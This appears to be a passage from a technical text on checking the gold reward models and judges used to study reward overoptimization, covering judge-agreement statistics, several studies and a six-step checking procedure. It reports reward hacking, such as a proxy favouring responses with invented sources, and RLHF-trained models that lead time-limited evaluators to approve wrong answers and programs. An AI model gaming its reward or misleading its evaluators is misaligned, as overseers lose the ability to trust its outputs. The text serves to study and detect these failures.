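Suppose 48% of the starting policy's responses are weak, 50% are sound, and 2% cite invented sources. People prefer sound responses to weak ones, and prefer both to responses that cite invented sources. The proxy scores responses with invented sources highest and weak responses lowest. The table shows how often the gold agrees with people on each type of comparison. The last column is for comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, each with the highest proxy score among 64 samples.

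| Comparison | Gold agrees with people | Share of comparisons, starting policy | Share of comparisons, best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses of the same kind | 70% | 48.1% | 60.2% |
| Sound against weak | 95% | 48.0% | 0.0% |
| Invented sources against either other kind | 20% | 3.9% | 39.8% |
| Overall agreement | | 80.0% | 50.1% |

Only one response in 50 has invented sources, but 73% of sets of 64 responses contain at least one, and the proxy then picks one of these. The easy comparisons between sound and weak responses also disappear. The best-of-64 picks would have a win rate against the starting policy's responses of 77% when judged by the gold and 21% when judged by people.

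A test on ordinary responses would hardly reveal the problem. If the gold handled invented sources as well as it handles weak responses, its overall agreement would rise only from 80% to 83%, and with 500 test comparisons the sampling error alone is about ±3.5 points.

Stiennon and colleagues measured a drop of this kind with real labelers. The overlap metric ROUGE agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from their supervised models, but on only about 50% when the summaries came from a policy trained on human feedback. Agreement therefore fell to chance even though that policy hadn't been trained against ROUGE. The study's reward models still agreed with labelers 62% of the time on the same kind of comparison.

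### Correlations that come from the prompts

A judge can also look accurate because it recognizes which prompts get good answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 grade, on a 0–100 scale, four responses from Llama models to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Each response already had a reference score from an earlier pipeline.

The grades correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all responses, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the response with the highest grade achieved 21.0% (interval 18.9% to 23.3%) of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given, a percentage Landesberg calls "recovery".

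Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% in the grades. When every answer to a hard question is poor, a judge that grades them all low raises the overall correlation without helping to choose between them. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different grades, so 67% of pairs tied.

Adding a deliberately bad response to each set raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the original four responses apart. Landesberg also compared five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

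| Judge | Correlation, all responses | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation was too optimistic for every judge. In a pilot closer to an ordinary best-of-n experiment, with four responses from a single model, the overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was only 2.2%. However, the pilot had just 24 prompts, and its reference scores came from GPT-5.2.

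Asking the judge to compare responses directly gave mixed results. On 7,000 matched pairs, direct comparison cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%, partly because the set included 500 easy pairs. But when GPT-5 compared all four responses to each of 40 prompts with one another, recovery was 68.6%, lower than the 79.8% from grading each response separately.

These results concern a judge that selects responses, whereas a gold usually only scores them. Within-prompt accuracy still matters for a gold, because every checkpoint answers the same prompts and differences between prompts cancel when a researcher compares two checkpoints. A gold with a low within-prompt correlation may be poor at picking the best response but can still measure an average well, because random errors average out over thousands of prompts. The dangerous errors are those that grow with whichever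 properties of the responses optimization changes, and a correlation doesn't distinguish them from random errors. Landesberg's reference scores are also proxies for quality, and the study didn't test repeated optimization.

### Judging reward models by how they overoptimize

A researcher can optimize against a reward model and measure the result instead of relying on agreement. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, did this for 14 existing reward models on the 500 problems of MATH500. Their gold was Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen-2.5-7B, a reward model that scores each step of a solution. They chose it because it performed best when selecting from 64 answers. They used the correctness of the final answer as a second gold.

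For each proxy, they ran best-of-n up to 1,024 samples and fitted the best-of-n formula from Gao and colleagues to the gold scores, giving a curve $f$, and to the proxy scores, giving a curve $g$. Their degree of overoptimization is the area between the curves divided by the area under the gold curve:

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $k$ is the end of the measured range. If the proxy score rises as $x$ and the gold score as $x(1-0.25x)$, then up to $x=2$ the area between the curves is 0.67, the area under the gold curve is 1.33, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The gold score hasn't fallen in that range, so $\gamma$ can be large before any decline. Because $\gamma$ uses the absolute difference, a proxy that is merely too strict also gets a high $\gamma$.

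Under the answer-based gold, $\gamma$ predicted the accuracy of PPO-trained policies with $r^2$ above 0.7. It also predicted best-of-64 accuracy, but $\gamma$ comes from MATH500 problems and the same selection method, so the best-of-64 result on MATH500 is weaker evidence than the PPO result or a similar one on problems from the Chinese college entrance exam.

Kim and colleagues then checked whether a test needing less computation could predict $\gamma$, since measuring it took over 500,000 model runs per reward model. A test that pairs human-written solutions with wrong answers from an unaligned GPT-4, as the RewardBench benchmark does, barely predicted $\gamma$ ($r^2$ of 0.03 or less). The solutions and wrong answers differed so much in length and style that reward models could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. A test in which the reward model had to score one correct solution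 above nine wrong ones from various models predicted $\gamma$ far better, with $r^2$ between 0.80 and 0.94.

The learned gold and the answer key gave similar results, with $r^2$ values that differed by at most 0.11 for any test. The Skywork model was therefore a reasonable substitute for the key, at least on these problems and up to 1,024 samples, partly because the researchers had picked it for its performance on mathematics.

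Kim and colleagues warn against choosing a test only because it predicts $\gamma$. One test with an $r^2$ close to 0.9 for $\gamma$ had an $r^2$ of 0.74 for PPO results, while another test had an $r^2$ above 0.83 for PPO results.

In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues trained nine versions of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, each on preferences from a different reward model, and collected 12,190 human votes comparing the results. A reward model's accuracy on individual human comparisons best predicted how the model trained on its preferences did in these votes. How well the reward model ranked whole language models had almost no relationship with the votes. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators had also done well at ranking whole models.

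Accuracy predicted the votes best, with a correlation of 0.80, when Frick and colleagues gave most weight to the categories of prompt where each reward model was weakest. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, led to the lowest-rated policy, which was rated about the same as the untrained Llama model. These correlations are uncertain because there were only nine reward models. DPO on a fixed set of responses also applies less optimization pressure than a long PPO run.

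*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that reward models with similar accuracy can lead to different policies, and that accuracy alone may not reveal overoptimization. It also found that adding responses per prompt was more effective than adding prompts when the labeling budget was fixed.

### Human ratings along the curve

The most direct check is to have people rate responses from several points on the curve. Stiennon and colleagues did this with summaries and found that labelers' ratings rose and then fell. A gold would pass this check only if its ratings of the same summaries showed the same fall.

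Stiennon and colleagues also checked the labelers. In an earlier project, labelers had liked summaries that the researchers considered poor, so the researchers trained the new labelers and monitored their choices. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). Agreement does not guarantee that a label is correct, because two people can both be wrong, especially when neither has time to check.

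Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on human approval makes it more likely to mislead evaluators. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. Each task had a standard of correctness separate from the evaluators' judgments, so the researchers could tell when evaluators were wrong.

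| Task | Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions | Reward model trained for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. If about half the answers are wrong, the increase in false approvals in the first row would by itself raise approval by roughly 12 points, enough to account for the whole gain. The evaluators didn't put in less effort after training. They spent slightly longer on the programs, but incorrect programs often passed every test they wrote.

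If these evaluators had been the gold, the experiment would have shown three successful training runs. Their ratings were also poor before training. The evaluators misjudged 41% to 43% of the answers to questions, compared with the 50% they would have misjudged by guessing.

### Whether the training was realistic

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and argue that flaws in the training setup caused much of the effect. In the question task, the software cut the passages so short that the policy lacked the information to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding convincing but could not check it. This left the policy with little to learn except how to sound convincing. In the programming task, the software also truncated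 about a third of the prompts.

Chandna and colleagues reran the setting that used Chatbot Arena votes, but gave both the policy and the reward model full passages and used a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no reward hacking. When they kept the other changes but again shortened the policy's passages and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. Wen told them that limited information was an intended part of a realistic human-evaluation setup. They reply that the original paper doesn't mention this.

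The rerun covers one of the three settings and includes no human evaluators. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Still, their criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training causes this effect at the reported size.

What produced the arguments matters less for choosing a gold, because evaluators who had the passage still approved more of the wrong ones after training. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself as a control, correctness improved and the policy misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong. People under a time limit are therefore an unreliable gold when the training reward can't check the facts either.

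More time probably helps evaluators. The correct answers in the question task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time allowed or the evaluators' skill, so their study doesn't show how much time is enough. A researcher with a fixed budget should still probably pay for fewer, more careful ratings from people who have the sources at hand.

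### What several golds can show

A second automatic gold can score every response, which careful human raters can't do. If its scores start to fall while the first gold's keep rising, as happened with T5-XXL and PaLM 2, at least one of them is misscoring the responses from late in optimization. People should read the responses on which the two golds disagree, because the scores alone don't show which gold is wrong.

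Averaging the two gold scores would hide a disagreement between them. If one rises by 1.0 point and the other falls by 0.6, the average rises by 0.2 and looks like a modest success.

Agreement is harder to interpret. Afrin and Shihab show why using the variance of the judges' errors. Suppose $J$ golds have errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The error of their average then has variance

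$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right),$$

and their expected disagreement, measured as the average squared distance from the panel's mean score, is $\sigma^2\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$. For five golds and $\sigma^2=1$, the formulas give:

| Correlation of errors | Disagreement | Error variance of the average | Equivalent number of independent golds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
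| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.1 |

Disagreement and the error of the average add up to $\sigma^2$, so for golds of a given accuracy, the panel that agrees most has the least accurate average. Low disagreement could also mean that all the golds are accurate, and we can't tell which is the case from the scores alone. Adding more golds of the same kind hardly helps. With an error correlation of 0.5, the average of a hundred golds is only as accurate as the average of 1.98 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that number above two.

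Afrin and Shihab recommend comparing judges with two outside measures of quality that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a judge from outside the panel. Suppose a gold's error has variance 1, and each outside measure has its own random error with variance 0.5. Subtracting one outside measure from the gold's score gives an apparent error variance of 1.5. Subtracting each measure separately and taking the covariance of the two differences gives 1, because the measures' errors are unrelated and add nothing to the covariance. If those errors had a covariance of 0.3, as they might for two related language models, the estimate would be 1.3.

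### A checking procedure

The checks below start with the least expensive, so that a researcher can reject a bad gold before running an experiment or collecting human ratings.

1. State the failure of interest in terms that a reader could recognize in a response, such as "cites a source that doesn't exist". "Lower quality" is too vague to test. A failure that appears only across many responses, such as repeating one opening line, needs its own measure.

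2. Plant the failure in ordinary responses and confirm that the gold's score falls. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their larger reward model preferred the original 97.2% of the time. Some planted changes should also work against a suspected bias. The same model preferred improved summaries 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for people, but when the improvement made the summary shorter, its rate was 62.6% and people's was 76.4%. The size of the penalty matters too, because a small one can disappear under gains elsewhere.

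3. Choose a second gold of different origin, and run the planted examples through it as well. It should come from a different model family and different preference data, and it shouldn't have labeled the proxy's training comparisons. An answer key or a simple count is better still where one applies.

4. Sample responses across the whole optimization range for human rating, using the same prompts at each point. Raters shouldn't know which checkpoint wrote a response, and they need enough time and the relevant sources. With 400 comparisons per checkpoint against a fixed baseline, a fall in the win rate from 60% to 50% would be statistically detectable about four times in five. Five checkpoints would take 2,000 judgments, which is too few to fit a scaling law but enough to show whether people see a large decline that the gold misses.

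5. Read the responses with the highest scores, especially those that both the proxy and the gold rate highly. A random sample can miss a rare exploit, and a response that deceives both evaluators produces no gap between their scores. Reading should include checking claims against their sources, since a convincing response can mislead the researcher as well.

6. Report both golds' curves separately, next to the proxy's, with the human ratings and their intervals at the checkpoints where people judged. If the golds disagree about where the peak is, give both positions. If people disagree with both golds, show the responses that caused the disagreement, and don't rescale either gold until its curve fits.
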